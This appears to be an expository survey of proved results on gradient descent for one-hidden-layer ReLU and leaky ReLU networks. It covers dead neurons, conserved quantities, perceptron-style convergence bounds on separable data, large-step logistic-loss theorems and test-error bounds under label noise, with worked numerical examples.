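# Gradient descent on one-hidden-layer ReLU and leaky ReLU networks: what has been proved about convergence and feature learning, and from which starting weights

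## The network, the training rule and what a convergence proof can claim

A neural network with one hidden layer is among the simplest models that people train by gradient descent. The network computes several weighted sums of its inputs, passes each sum through a function whose graph has a single bend, and adds up the results using a second set of weights. Training starts from weights that are usually random and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the error on a set of examples. This tends to work well in practice, but it is harder to prove that it must work, and the proofs rest on assumptions about the data, the number of hidden units or the starting weights. Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) write in *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* that a general theory for finite networks from arbitrary starting weights "remains elusive". The existing theorems each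 cover a particular setting, and researchers use "convergence" to mean different guarantees.

### The network, the losses and the algorithms

The network computes

f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1 · x) + a_2 σ(w_2 · x) + … + a_m σ(w_m · x).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the m hidden units, or neurons, has a vector w_j of first-layer weights and a single second-layer weight a_j, and m is the width of the network. The activation σ(z) is max(0, z) for the ReLU (rectified linear unit) and max(αz, z) for the leaky ReLU, where α is the slope on negative inputs and lies between 0 and 1. A neuron is active on x when w_j · x is positive. Some researchers divide the sum by m, which matters a good deal when m is very large. A constant offset inside each neuron needs no separate treatment, because adding an input coordinate with the same value for every example has the same effect, as Dana, Pillaud-Vivien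 and Bach (2025) point out in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*.

Training uses n examples, each an input x_i with a label y_i, and a loss that measures how far f(x_i) is from y_i. The training loss L is the average over the examples. When the labels are real numbers, the usual choice is the square loss, ½(f(x) − y)². For classification into two classes, the labels are +1 and −1, and the product y f(x) is positive exactly when f(x) has the right sign. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), is zero once y f(x) reaches 1. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), is always positive. If the network can classify every example correctly, the logistic training loss can approach zero, but only as the weights grow without bound, so no finite weights minimize it.

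Gradient descent computes the gradient of L, the vector of its slopes with respect to all the weights, and subtracts η times that vector from the weights, where η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with the gradient on one randomly chosen example, or a few. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero, in which the weights move along a smooth path in continuous time. For neuron j the flow is

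dw_j/dt = a_j × the average over i of r_i σ′(w_j · x_i) x_i,

da_j/dt = the average over i of r_i σ(w_j · x_i).

Here r_i is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output f(x_i), which for the square loss is the remaining error y_i − f(x_i). *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) gives the flow in this form for each neuron, which shows that the other neurons affect neuron j only through the errors r_i.

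### Non-convexity and kinks

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Convex functions are easy to minimize because any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. If the first-layer weights are frozen and only the a_j are trained, f is linear in the a_j, so L is convex for all three losses. L is no longer convex when the first layer is trained too.

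Swapping neurons shows that the loss is not convex. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a network of two ReLU neurons trained to match a fixed "teacher" network with weight vectors v_1 and v_2. Both (v_1, v_2) and (v_2, v_1) reproduce the teacher exactly, so both have zero loss. Halfway between them, both neurons have the weight vector (v_1 + v_2)/2, and the network computes a different function with a positive loss. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima.

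A single weight is also enough to show the kinks. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, give the function (1 − max(w, 0))², the squared error of one ReLU neuron with a = 1 on one training example with x = 1 and y = 1. The function is flat at 1 to the left of zero, then follows a parabola that reaches 0 at w = 1. At w = 0 the slope jumps from 0 to −2, so the graph has a corner that bends downward. This violates the textbook assumption that the gradient changes gradually. Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects*, explain that such a corner also violates most of the weaker conditions that optimization theorists use instead.

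At a corner one can use the Clarke subdifferential, which consists of the limits of the gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. In the example it is the interval from −2 to 0. This interval contains 0, so w = 0 counts as a stationary point even though a small move to the right lowers the loss. Stationarity can therefore be a very weak condition for ReLU networks. In computations, most researchers set the derivative of the ReLU at 0 to 0.

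### One neuron, dead or merely slow

Gradient descent starts at w = −1 on the same single example, x = 1 and y = 1, with the second-layer weight fixed at 1 and the loss ½(σ(w) − 1)².

With the ReLU, the neuron's output and the derivative σ′ are both 0, so the gradient is zero, w stays at −1 forever and the loss stays at ½. A ReLU neuron is called dead when w_j · x_i is negative on all the training inputs. Its weights never change, whatever the loss and whatever the other neurons do, because both formulas for the flow contain σ or σ′ and therefore vanish.

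With a leaky ReLU of slope α = 0.1, the neuron outputs −0.1, the error is 1.1 and the gradient is −0.11. Gradient flow therefore increases w toward the solution w = 1, slowly at first. It reaches zero after about 9.5 units of time and comes within one percent of the solution after another 4.6. With α = 0.01, reaching zero takes about 99.5 units. The gradient contains a factor of α while w is negative, so the time to reach zero grows roughly like 1/α.

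A neuron can also die during training. If the ReLU neuron starts at w = 3, where the gradient is 2, one step with η = 1.8 moves the weight to −0.6 and the neuron is dead. On an ordinary parabola with this curvature, gradient descent converges to the minimum for every step size below 2, and gradient flow on the ReLU neuron from w = 3 converges to 1. A theorem about gradient flow therefore does not automatically apply to gradient descent.

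A neuron can also cause a failure when it is inactive on only some of the data. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example with one neuron and two inputs that point in partly opposite directions. The neuron starts out inactive on one input, which has a positive label, and gradient descent keeps it inactive there while fitting the other, so training ends in a local minimum that is not global. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* (2018) shows that inactivity is the only way to get stuck in a setting with linearly separable data, where some linear rule classifies every example correctly. At a suboptimal stationary point in that setting, all the hidden neurons output zero on every example that still has a loss.

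### Rescaling and the conserved quantity

Both activations are positively homogeneous, meaning σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c > 0. Multiplying w_j by c and dividing a_j by c therefore leaves the function f unchanged, so every solution belongs to an infinite family of equivalent ones, some with very large weights in one layer and very small weights in the other. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) stress in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that this makes proofs difficult. Near such an unbalanced solution, a tiny change in the layer with small weights can alter the gradient drastically, and the loss itself does not keep the weights bounded.

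They also proved that gradient flow takes care of the problem. Homogeneity implies zσ′(z) = σ(z). Take the dot product of w_j with the formula for dw_j/dt: each term r_i σ′(w_j · x_i)(w_j · x_i) becomes r_i σ(w_j · x_i), and the result is exactly a_j times da_j/dt. Hence a_j² and ‖w_j‖² grow at the same rate, and

a_j² − ‖w_j‖² stays constant for every neuron,

for any differentiable loss and any data, provided that both layers train. If both layers start small, they stay nearly balanced. If |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ at the start, with nonzero weights, then a_j can never change sign, because passing through zero would require ‖w_j‖² to be negative or both weights to vanish together.

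The law is exact only for gradient flow. A gradient descent step of size η changes the quantity by η² times the difference between the squared gradients of the two layers, so small steps preserve it approximately. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network for 10,000 steps, starting with each layer's squared norm at about 0.1, and the three norms ended at 42.90, 43.76 and 43.68. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the balance drifts even under gradient flow when the activation is not homogeneous.

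In the one-neuron problem with both a and w free, the starting weights determine whether training succeeds. With the leaky ReLU, any start on the line a = −w, such as a = 1, w = −1, has a² − w² = 0. The two weights shrink toward zero together, and the flow ends at the origin, a saddle (a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others) with loss ½. Every other start reaches zero loss. If |a| is larger, w changes sign if needed, and if |w| is larger, a does. With the ReLU, the flow succeeds only from starts with w > 0 and a > −w. These fill 135 of the 360 degrees around the origin, so if a and w are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance, training succeeds with probability 3/8, whatever the variance.

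### Three guarantees that share a name

The weakest guarantee is that the gradient tends to zero, or that any limit of the weights is a stationary point. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) gives the classical version for smooth functions, and Davis and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks whose weights stay bounded. The dead neuron at w = −1 satisfies this guarantee from the first step, even though it learns nothing.

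A stronger guarantee is that the training loss reaches its global minimum or approaches its lowest possible value in the limit. With the square loss and enough neurons, this usually means zero loss, so the network fits every example. Such guarantees are often conditional or come without a rate. For infinitely wide networks, Petit and colleagues prove that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum, but they assume convergence rather than prove it. Li and colleagues prove that their two-neuron flow reaches the teacher, but that theorem doesn't bound the time this takes. Dana and colleagues show that the loss in their setting falls exponentially, at a rate of at least order 1/n.

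The last guarantee is a bound on the test error, the error on new examples from the same source as the training data. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) prove one for leaky ReLU networks in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*. Let OPT be the smallest classification error that any linear rule through the origin achieves. For a broad class of data distributions, the trained network's error is at most about the square root of OPT, up to logarithmic factors. If OPT is 1 percent, the bound is about 10 percent before those factors, ten times the error of the best linear rule.

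Low training loss and low test error do not imply one another. Dana and colleagues ran experiments with labels drawn at random, independently of the inputs, so there was no pattern to learn, yet with few enough examples the training loss still reached zero. Conversely, a bound on the test error, such as that of Frei and colleagues, can hold without the training loss coming near its minimum. The two coincide when researchers train on the population loss, an average over the entire distribution of inputs, as Li and colleagues do, but this requires unlimited data.

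### Five claims about the starting weights

"Any initialization" is also ambiguous. Read literally, it means every possible set of starting weights. Frei and colleagues proved a result of this kind for leaky ReLU networks of any width. No such theorem about global minimization can hold in general for ReLU networks on a finite data set, because starting with every neuron dead is a counterexample.

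A slightly weaker claim covers every start outside a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume, such as the line a = −w in the plane. A random draw from a continuous distribution lands in such a set with probability zero. Results of this type go back to *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), which treats twice-differentiable functions whose saddles all have a direction of downward curvature. ReLU losses are not twice differentiable, so Li and colleagues needed a different argument for two neurons. Their inputs are Gaussian, which helps because any neuron with a nonzero weight vector is active on half of all inputs and so cannot be dead. Training may still be slow from starts close to the exceptional set. In the leaky one-neuron problem, a start at distance δ from the line a = −w takes time that grows like log(1/δ) to move away from it.

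Other theorems guarantee success with high probability from a random start at any scale, so they still apply if all the starting weights are multiplied by the same constant. Dana and colleagues prove this when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the network has at least 4 log(n/ε) neurons, where ε is the allowed probability of failure.

More often the random start must have a prescribed scale, either small or large. A neuron's direction turns at a speed proportional to 1/‖w_j‖, so neurons with small weights rotate a long way before they grow. Li and colleagues use this to show that both neurons first gather near the average of the two teacher directions if the Gaussian start is small enough, with a typical weight size that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Large starting weights, suitably scaled, lead to lazy training, in which the weights barely move relative to their size. *When Both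 Layers Learn* (2026) proves convergence for a network with two hidden neurons and a linear target, but notes that a Gaussian start at that width has an unavoidable constant probability of failure.

Finally, a theorem may require the starting weights to meet an explicit condition. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, train two ReLU neurons with the logistic loss on the points −1, 0 and 1, labeled +1, −1 and +1. The neurons have input weights w and −w and share a bias b. If b ≤ −|w| at the start, the input weights and the bias never move. If |w| > |b| at the start and the step size is below |w|/2, gradient descent drives the loss to zero. Dana and colleagues allow a random start of any scale but require |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ for every neuron. They also construct a case that violates this condition, with two inputs and two neurons, in which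 the second-layer weights take on the same sign and the loss never reaches zero. The condition is easy to arrange on purpose, but PyTorch's default settings are very unlikely to satisfy it for every neuron.

### Two tests of feature learning

The features of a network are the functions σ(w_j · x) that its hidden neurons compute. A model with fixed features keeps them as they were at the start and trains only the output weights, which amounts to fitting a linear model of those features. Feature learning means that the features adapt to the data, and there are two ways to check for it.

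A direct test of feature learning is whether the directions w_j/‖w_j‖ change in a way that reflects the data or the target. Growth in the length of w_j does not count because, by homogeneity, scaling up a_j would have the same effect on the network's output. Li and colleagues' neurons clearly meet this test, since they turn toward the average of the teacher's two directions and then separate, one toward each.

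The more demanding check is whether the trained network has lower error than any fixed-feature method can achieve with the same data. Proving this requires an upper bound on the network's error and a lower bound on the error of every fixed-feature method. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that gives such comparisons for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space. In these cases, a trained network finds those directions and needs fewer examples. A network can pass the first check without any proof that it passes the second. For instance, the guarantee of Frei and colleagues compares the network with the best linear rule and allows the network to do worse, so it shows no advantage over a linear classifier even if every neuron rotates during training.

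## Leaky ReLU networks on linearly separable data, from any start

A leaky ReLU neuron receives some gradient from every example that the network has not yet fitted, because its slope is never smaller than α. When the data are linearly separable, this is enough to guarantee that training succeeds from any starting weights, at any width. Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017) proved this in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*. They adapted the classical argument for the perceptron, a 1958 algorithm that learns a linear classifier by adding each misclassified example, multiplied by its label, to a weight vector.

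### The hinge-loss setting

Suppose that every input has norm at most R, and that some unit vector u separates the data with margin at least γ, meaning y_i (u · x_i) ≥ γ for every training example. Half of the second-layer weights a_j equal 1/√m, the other half equal −1/√m, and all stay fixed during training. Fixing them reduces expressive power only a little. Because the activation is homogeneous, any network with m/2 neurons and arbitrary second-layer weights can be rewritten in this form with m neurons.

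Only the first-layer weights w_j train, from any starting values. SGD draws one example (x, y) at a time and uses the hinge loss. If y f(x) is at least 1, nothing changes. Otherwise every neuron moves by

w_j ← w_j + η a_j y σ′(w_j · x) x,

where σ′ is α or 1, depending on whether the neuron is active. The step size η can be any positive number. Brutzkus and colleagues set the slope at the kink to 1.

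### Counting the updates

Let W be the matrix whose rows are the w_j, and let V be the matrix whose rows are a_j u, the linear separator scaled by each neuron's output weight. The norm ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and ⟨W, V⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Since the a_j² add up to 1, ‖V‖ = 1. The network with weights V computes ½(1 + α)(u · x), which is linear in x.

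The proof follows two quantities through each update.

The inner product ⟨W, V⟩ increases by η times the sum over j of a_j² σ′(w_j · x) y (u · x). Each slope σ′(w_j · x) is at least α, y (u · x) is at least γ by the margin condition, and the a_j² sum to 1, so the increase is at least ηαγ.

Each SGD update increases ‖W‖² by at most 2η + η²R². The change is the sum of a cross term and a squared term. The cross term is 2ηy Σ_j a_j σ′(w_j · x)(w_j · x), which equals 2ηy f(x) because zσ′(z) = σ(z). This is less than 2η because SGD only updates when y f(x) < 1. The squared term is η² Σ_j a_j² σ′(w_j · x)² ‖x‖², which is at most η²R².

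After T updates from W = 0, the inner product is at least ηαγT, while the norm is at most the square root of T(2η + η²R²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ⟨W, V⟩ ≤ ‖W‖ ‖V‖ = ‖W‖. Hence

ηαγT ≤ √(T(2η + η²R²)), which gives T ≤ (R² + 2/η) / (α²γ²).

A quantity that grows like T cannot stay below one that grows like √T, so the updates must stop. They stop only when every example has y f(x) ≥ 1, which means the training loss is zero. The bound on the number of updates does not depend on the width m.

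The cap limits the number of updates, excluding draws that leave the weights unchanged. If SGD goes through the data in passes, each pass before training finishes contains at least one update, so the cap also limits the number of those passes.

With η = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the cap is 300/α² updates, which is 300 at α = 1 (a linear network), 1,200 at α = 0.5 and 30,000 at α = 0.1. As η grows, the term 2/η goes to zero, because the target value of 1 becomes negligible next to the size of the weights and SGD behaves more like a perceptron, which updates only on mistakes. The perceptron's own cap is R²/γ², which is 100 here.

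The dependence on γ is close to the best possible. Brutzkus and colleagues prove a lower bound using d orthogonal unit inputs, all labeled +1, for which γ = 1/√d. An update on one input leaves the output on the others unchanged, so training from a zero start needs at least one update per input, or d = 1/γ² in total. Take d = 100, R = 1 and η = 1. After one update on an input, the output there is (1 + α)/2, which is below 1 unless α = 1. After the second it exceeds 1. Training therefore takes 200 updates for any α strictly between 0 and 1, far below the worst-case cap of 30,000 at α = 0.1. On this data, the cap greatly overstates how much a small slope slows training.

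### What a nonzero start adds

If training starts at W_0, the inner product may begin as low as −‖W_0‖ and the norm begins at ‖W_0‖. The inequality becomes

ηαγT ≤ 2‖W_0‖ + √(T(2η + η²R²)).

Let T_0 be the cap from a zero start, and let S = 2‖W_0‖/(ηαγ), which is roughly the number of updates needed to undo a start that points the wrong way. Solving the quadratic gives T ≤ T_0 + √(T_0 S) + S. The numbers below again use η = 1, R = 1 and γ = 0.1.

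| Slope α | Cap from zero | Cap for ‖W_0‖ = 10 | Cap for ‖W_0‖ = 100 | Actual updates on 100 orthogonal inputs, from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | about 740 | about 3,070 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,200 | about 2,290 | about 7,390 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | about 39,700 | about 74,500 | 200 |

The result holds from every start. The leaky one-neuron problem with both layers trained required excluding a set of starts of measure zero, but that isn't needed here because the second layer cannot shrink.

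The bound is independent of width only if ‖W_0‖ does not grow with the width. Brutzkus and colleagues ensure this by starting each neuron with norm at most 1/√m, so that ‖W_0‖ ≤ 1 at every width. If each neuron started with norm 1, ‖W_0‖ would be √m, and a network with 10,000 neurons would fall in the table's column for ‖W_0‖ = 100. Training would still succeed, but the bound would grow with the width.

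With a zero start, all neurons with the same a_j receive identical updates, so the network never contains more than two different neurons, however wide it is.

### Why the argument fails for the ReLU

The estimate for the norm also holds at α = 0, but the estimate for the inner product does not. For a ReLU, an update raises ⟨W, V⟩ by at least ηγ times the sum of a_j² over only the active neurons, and that sum is zero if no neuron is active on x, so the cap goes to infinity as α goes to 0.

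For the leaky ReLU, moving from W in the direction V lowers the hinge loss at a rate of at least αγ times the fraction of examples with y f(x) < 1. Every stationary point is therefore a global minimum, even though the loss is not convex. For the ReLU, Brutzkus and colleagues show that every linearly separable data set has local minima that are not global. *Learning ReLU Networks on Linearly Separable Data* proves that SGD with suitable random noise still reaches zero loss for a ReLU network of any width from any start.

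### From a count of updates to a test error

The cap on updates also limits the test error. The final weights depend only on W_0 and the sequence of examples that triggered updates. Since at most M examples did so, at least n − M did not change the weights, and they serve as a test set on which the network makes no mistakes. If n ≥ 2M, a standard compression bound then gives a test error of at most 8M log(n/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ.

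With M = 1,200 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 18 percent for a million examples and about 2 percent for ten million. These are large data sets for an easy problem, but the bound does not depend on the width. A wide enough network also has global minima with high test error, so the bound relies on which minimum SGD reaches. Brutzkus and colleagues trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons on 3,000 images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5, and all three reached zero training loss and generalized well.

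### The logistic loss and large steps

The logistic loss is never zero, so gradient descent never stops updating, and a proof cannot bound the number of updates. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a different argument in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*. They study gradient descent on the full training set, with inputs of norm at most 1 and a network that averages over m neurons, f(x) = (1/m) Σ a_j σ(w_j · x), where each a_j is fixed at +1 or −1. The step size is mη, so the distance a single neuron moves does not depend on the width m.

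Example i's term in the gradient has the factor 1/(1 + e^(y_i f(x_i))), which is close to 1 for a badly misclassified example and close to 0 for a well-fitted one. Let G be the average of these factors over the data. With V defined as before, which now has norm ‖V‖ = √m, each step raises ⟨W, V⟩ by at least mηαγG. The sum of G over all steps is therefore at most a constant times ‖W‖, so G must become small unless the weights grow fast.

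Repeating the earlier estimate of the norm would let ‖W‖ grow like √t after t steps, which gives a rate of only 1/√t. Cai and colleagues instead follow the distance from W to a fixed multiple of V. One part of that multiple grows with the logarithm of the number of steps and is long enough to make the loss tiny. The other part, η/(2γ) times V, absorbs the error that large steps introduce. The squared distance falls by roughly 2mη times the current loss at each step, and since it cannot become negative, the losses cannot add up to much. After t steps from any start, the average loss is at most

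(1 + 8 log²(γ²ηt)/α² + 8κ²/α² + η²) / (γ²ηt) + ‖W_0‖² / (mηt).

The constant κ measures how far the activation is from being homogeneous. With γ = 0.1, α = 0.5, a zero start, κ near zero and a million steps, increasing the step size η first lowers the bound and then raises it. The bound is about 0.27 for η = 1, 0.016 for η = 100 and 1.0 for η = 10,000, compared with a loss of 0.69 at the start.

During these early steps the loss may oscillate. Once it falls below thresholds of order 1/η and 1/n, it decreases at every step and is at most 2/(α²γ²η(t − s)), where s is the step at which this happens. The bound on s grows in proportion to η when η is large. Choosing η in proportion to the total number of steps T balances the two phases and gives a final loss of order 1/T². This rate is not always possible without the oscillation. Cai and colleagues construct a data set of two examples on which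 the loss stays above a constant times 1/t in every run where it decreases steadily.

The constants are large. For n = 1,000 examples with γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the theorem with the 1/T² rate applies only after about three billion steps.

### Conditions that exclude the exact leaky ReLU

Cai and colleagues place three conditions on the activation φ, besides a continuous derivative:

- the slope |φ′(z)| lies between α and 1, with α > 0;
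- the slope changes gradually, |φ′(x) − φ′(y)| ≤ β|x − y|;
- φ is nearly homogeneous, |φ(z) − zφ′(z)| ≤ κ.

The exact leaky ReLU satisfies the first and third conditions, with κ = 0, but not the second, because its slope jumps at zero. A smoothed version satisfies all the conditions, for example a line plus a small multiple of the softplus function log(1 + e^z). If the slope rises from α to 1 over an interval of length h, β is at least (1 − α)/h, so the bounds get worse as the smoothed activation approaches the exact leaky ReLU.

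The gradual change of slope matters only for the second phase, in which the loss decreases steadily. The argument for the average loss does not use it, and *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a large-step theorem for the exact leaky ReLU. The step size is roughly η divided by the current loss. After 1/(αγ²) steps, the smallest loss so far is at most exp(−α²γ²η/4), which can be made as small as desired by increasing η. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, 200 steps with η of about 22,000 bring the smallest loss to at most about one in a million. The theorem assumes that the weights start at zero. The proof also works from other starts, with an extra term that becomes negligible as η grows.

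Their bound contains 1/α where the hinge-loss cap has 1/α², because they track the actual slopes of the neurons. Brutzkus and colleagues instead use the smallest possible slope in one estimate and the largest in the other. Tracking the actual slopes also lowers the hinge-loss cap to R²/(αγ²) + 2/(ηα²γ²), which at α = 0.1 is 21,000 updates instead of 30,000.

### Any step size, batch size and start

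Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, extended the large-step theory to SGD and to K classes. Their theorem holds for every η > 0, every batch size b and every W_0. It bounds the smallest expected loss over T steps by

(K − 1 + 4 log²(g²ηT) + 16κ² + 2η²(1 + 1/b)² + g²‖W_0‖²/m) / (g²ηT),

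where g = α(1 + γ) − 1 acts as an effective margin. For a fixed η this is a rate of 1/T up to logarithmic factors.

g must be positive, so α must exceed 1/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.1 the slope must stay above 0.909, which makes the activation nearly a straight line. This condition arises because, with several classes, a neuron has a separate weight vector for each class and may be active for one and inactive for another. Comparing two classes then mixes different slopes, which introduces an error of up to 1 − α. With two classes and a single output there is one inequality per example, and any α > 0 is enough. The activation must also satisfy the smoothness condition, so this theorem excludes the exact leaky ReLU too.

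With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.95, g is 0.045. For two classes, batches of one example, a zero start and a million steps, the bound is about 0.12 at η = 1 and about 0.40 at η = 100. Any step size eventually works, but the theorem does not show that large ones help. The theorem also applies to the best step in expectation, since random batches can push the loss back up after it has settled. Emmanouilidis and colleagues prove that these increases end after a bounded number of steps with high probability, and that they become rarer as the loss falls.

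### Separable data and the linear alternative

All these proofs need the vector u, because if no linear rule classifies the data, there is no V whose inner product with W must grow. Cai and colleagues observed the same two phases when they trained 20 smoothed leaky ReLU neurons on four points that no line separates, but their theorem does not cover that case. Nguyen and colleagues note that the theory of large steps still mostly concerns linear models or separable data. For a single fixed u, the perceptron argument can still work when some labels are wrong, which is how Frei and colleagues reached their bound in terms of OPT.

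On separable data, a linear classifier would do as well, as Brutzkus and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, the perceptron makes at most 100 updates, compared with 1,200 for the network at α = 0.5, and the compression bound on its test error is also twelve times smaller. The argument does not show that the hidden neurons learn anything a linear rule lacks. When W starts at zero, the cosine of the angle between W and V after T updates is at least √(T/T_0). A run that makes 900 of the 1,200 possible updates therefore ends within 30 degrees of V, the network that computes a linear function. The bound on the angle is weaker for shorter runs, and the direction of W after long training with the logistic loss is a separate question.

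The theory of linear models is also more developed than that of networks. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) proves this for linear classifiers with several classes, using a large constant step size. For two classes, *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that a step size of 1/ε reaches loss ε in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log(1/ε). For networks, the theorem of Cai and colleagues requires about 1/√ε steps.

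A second layer may still speed up training if it is trained too. Tyurin (2025), in *Gradient Descent as a Perceptron Algorithm*, studied a model that applies a two-weight filter to the input and then a linear rule, with no activation in between, so it can represent only linear functions. On 5,000 images from two classes of the CIFAR-10 data set, gradient descent separated the classes after about 20,000 steps, compared with 330,000 for a plain linear model at its best step size. On a data set of two nearby points in d dimensions, Tyurin proved that the perceptron needs on the order of d steps, while a slightly noisy perceptron-like version of the filtered model needs about √d. However, when there are fewer than (d + 2)/4 examples, the noiseless version never moves from a certain subspace of starting weights, whereas the ordinary perceptron converges from every start.

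## Leaky ReLU networks when some labels are wrong

When some labels are wrong, a linear rule may no longer fit all the data. Frei and colleagues used an adapted version of the perceptron argument to bound the network's test error in terms of OPT, the lowest error any linear rule can achieve.

### Adversarial noise and the soft margin

Let u now be the unit vector whose rule, sign(u · x), has error OPT. We can think of each label as starting out equal to sign(u · x) and an adversary then flipping it with a probability that may depend on x. This probability may equal 1 in whole regions, but its average over all inputs is OPT. This model is called adversarial label noise, and any labeling fits it for some value of OPT. Two milder models are random classification noise, which flips every label with the same probability, and Massart noise, which keeps the flip probability below a constant less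 than ½ at every x.

The inputs do need restrictions. Under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm reaches even a constant multiple of OPT for arbitrary input distributions. One thing that matters is how many inputs lie close to the boundary of the best linear rule. The soft margin function measures this:

p(γ) = the probability that |u · x| ≤ γ.

Frei, Cao and Gu used this function to analyze linear classifiers in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins* (2020) before applying it to networks. If the inputs have a hard margin, meaning that every input lies at least γ_0 from the boundary, then p(γ) = 0 for all γ below γ_0. If the inputs are anti-concentrated, meaning that their density along every direction is at most some constant U, then p(γ) ≤ 2Uγ. Standard Gaussian inputs have U ≈ 0.4, so at most 8 percent of them lie within 0.1 of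 any boundary through the origin.

### The theorem

The network has the same form as the one Brutzkus and colleagues trained, with second-layer weights fixed at ±1/√m, but it is trained on the logistic loss by online SGD, which draws a fresh example at every step. The inputs must have sub-exponential tails, meaning that for every unit vector v, the probability that |v · x| exceeds t shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t/C) for some constant C. The step size η can be at most 1/B², where B² is the mean squared norm of the inputs.

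Then for every γ between 0 and 1, and from every W_0, some iterate before step T has expected test error at most

(4/α) × [OPT + (C/γ) OPT (1 + log(1/OPT)) + p(γ)],

where T is of order max(1, ‖W_0‖) / (ηγ²(p(γ) + OPT)²).

The parameter γ appears only in the analysis, so one can choose whichever value gives the best bound. A small γ makes p(γ) small but the factor C/γ large. The width m does not appear in the result, and the starting weights affect only the number of steps.

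### What changes in the proof

As before, V is the matrix with rows a_j u, and the proof compares the growth of ⟨W, V⟩ with the growth of ‖W‖. An update on (x, y) is now multiplied by s = 1/(1 + e^(y f(x))), which is minus the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to y f(x). The update changes ⟨W, V⟩ by ηs × y(u · x) × (a weighted average of the neurons' slopes, which lies between α and 1).

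- If y(u · x) ≥ γ, the inner product rises by at least ηsαγ.
- If y(u · x) lies between 0 and γ, it does not fall.
- If the label disagrees with u, it falls by at most ηs|u · x|.

In all three cases, the change is at least ηγ(αs − ξ_x), where ξ_x is 0 in the first case, 1 in the second and 1 + |u · x|/γ in the third. The average of ξ_x over the distribution is the noise term ξ(γ), which is at most p(γ) plus the contribution of the wrong labels.

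Wrongly labeled inputs hurt training most when they are far from the boundary. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, a wrongly labeled input at distance 5 can lower the inner product by 5ηs, while a correctly labeled one at distance 0.1 may raise it by only 0.05ηs. It can take a hundred such correctly labeled inputs to offset the wrongly labeled one, which is why the theorem needs a condition on the tails.

Let g(W) be the average of s over the distribution. Each step uses a new example, so the expected increase in ⟨W, V⟩ at each step is at least ηγ(αg − ξ). Since s is at least ½ on a misclassified example, g is also a surrogate for the classification error, which is at most 2g. The logistic loss of a badly misclassified example can be arbitrarily large, but s never exceeds 1.

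The bound on the norm is almost the same when some labels are wrong. The cross term is 2ηs y f(x), and z/(1 + e^z) is at most 0.28, where z = y f(x), so ‖W‖² grows by at most 3η per step in expectation.

Suppose that training starts from zero weights and g stays above 2ξ/α for T steps. Then the inner product is at least ηγξT and the norm is at most √(3ηT), so T ≤ 3/(ηγ²ξ²). By that time, some iterate has g ≤ 2ξ/α and therefore error at most 4ξ/α. When g is near ξ/α, the wrong labels and the inputs near the boundary may cancel all the progress from the other examples, so the argument cannot show further improvement.

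For example, if the inputs have norm at most 1 and a hard margin γ = 0.1, with OPT = 0.001, α = 0.5 and η = 1, then ξ is at most (1 + 1/γ) OPT = 0.011. So some iterate within about the first 2.5 million examples has error at most 8.8 percent.

### Two kinds of data

If the data have a hard margin γ_0, the term p(γ) is zero. The error is then of order OPT/γ_0, up to logarithmic factors, after a number of steps of order 1/(ηγ_0² OPT²).

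For anti-concentrated inputs, the sum of OPT/γ and γ is smallest near γ = √OPT, which gives an error of order √OPT, up to logarithms. Frei and colleagues state an iteration count of order 1/(η OPT³) for this case, but putting γ = √OPT into the theorem gives the smaller count 1/(η OPT²). For standard Gaussian inputs, the condition on η adds a factor of d to the count, since the inputs' mean squared norm is d.

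The table shows these rates without their constants and logarithms. The last column includes them, for Gaussian inputs with α = 0.5 and the best choice of γ.

| OPT | OPT/γ_0 for γ_0 = 0.5 | OPT/γ_0 for γ_0 = 0.1 | √OPT | Full bound, Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 10% | above 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 51% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 6% |

Random guessing gives an error of 50 percent, so for Gaussian inputs the full bound is informative only when fewer than about one label in ten thousand is wrong. The theorem is better read as describing how the error scales with the noise.

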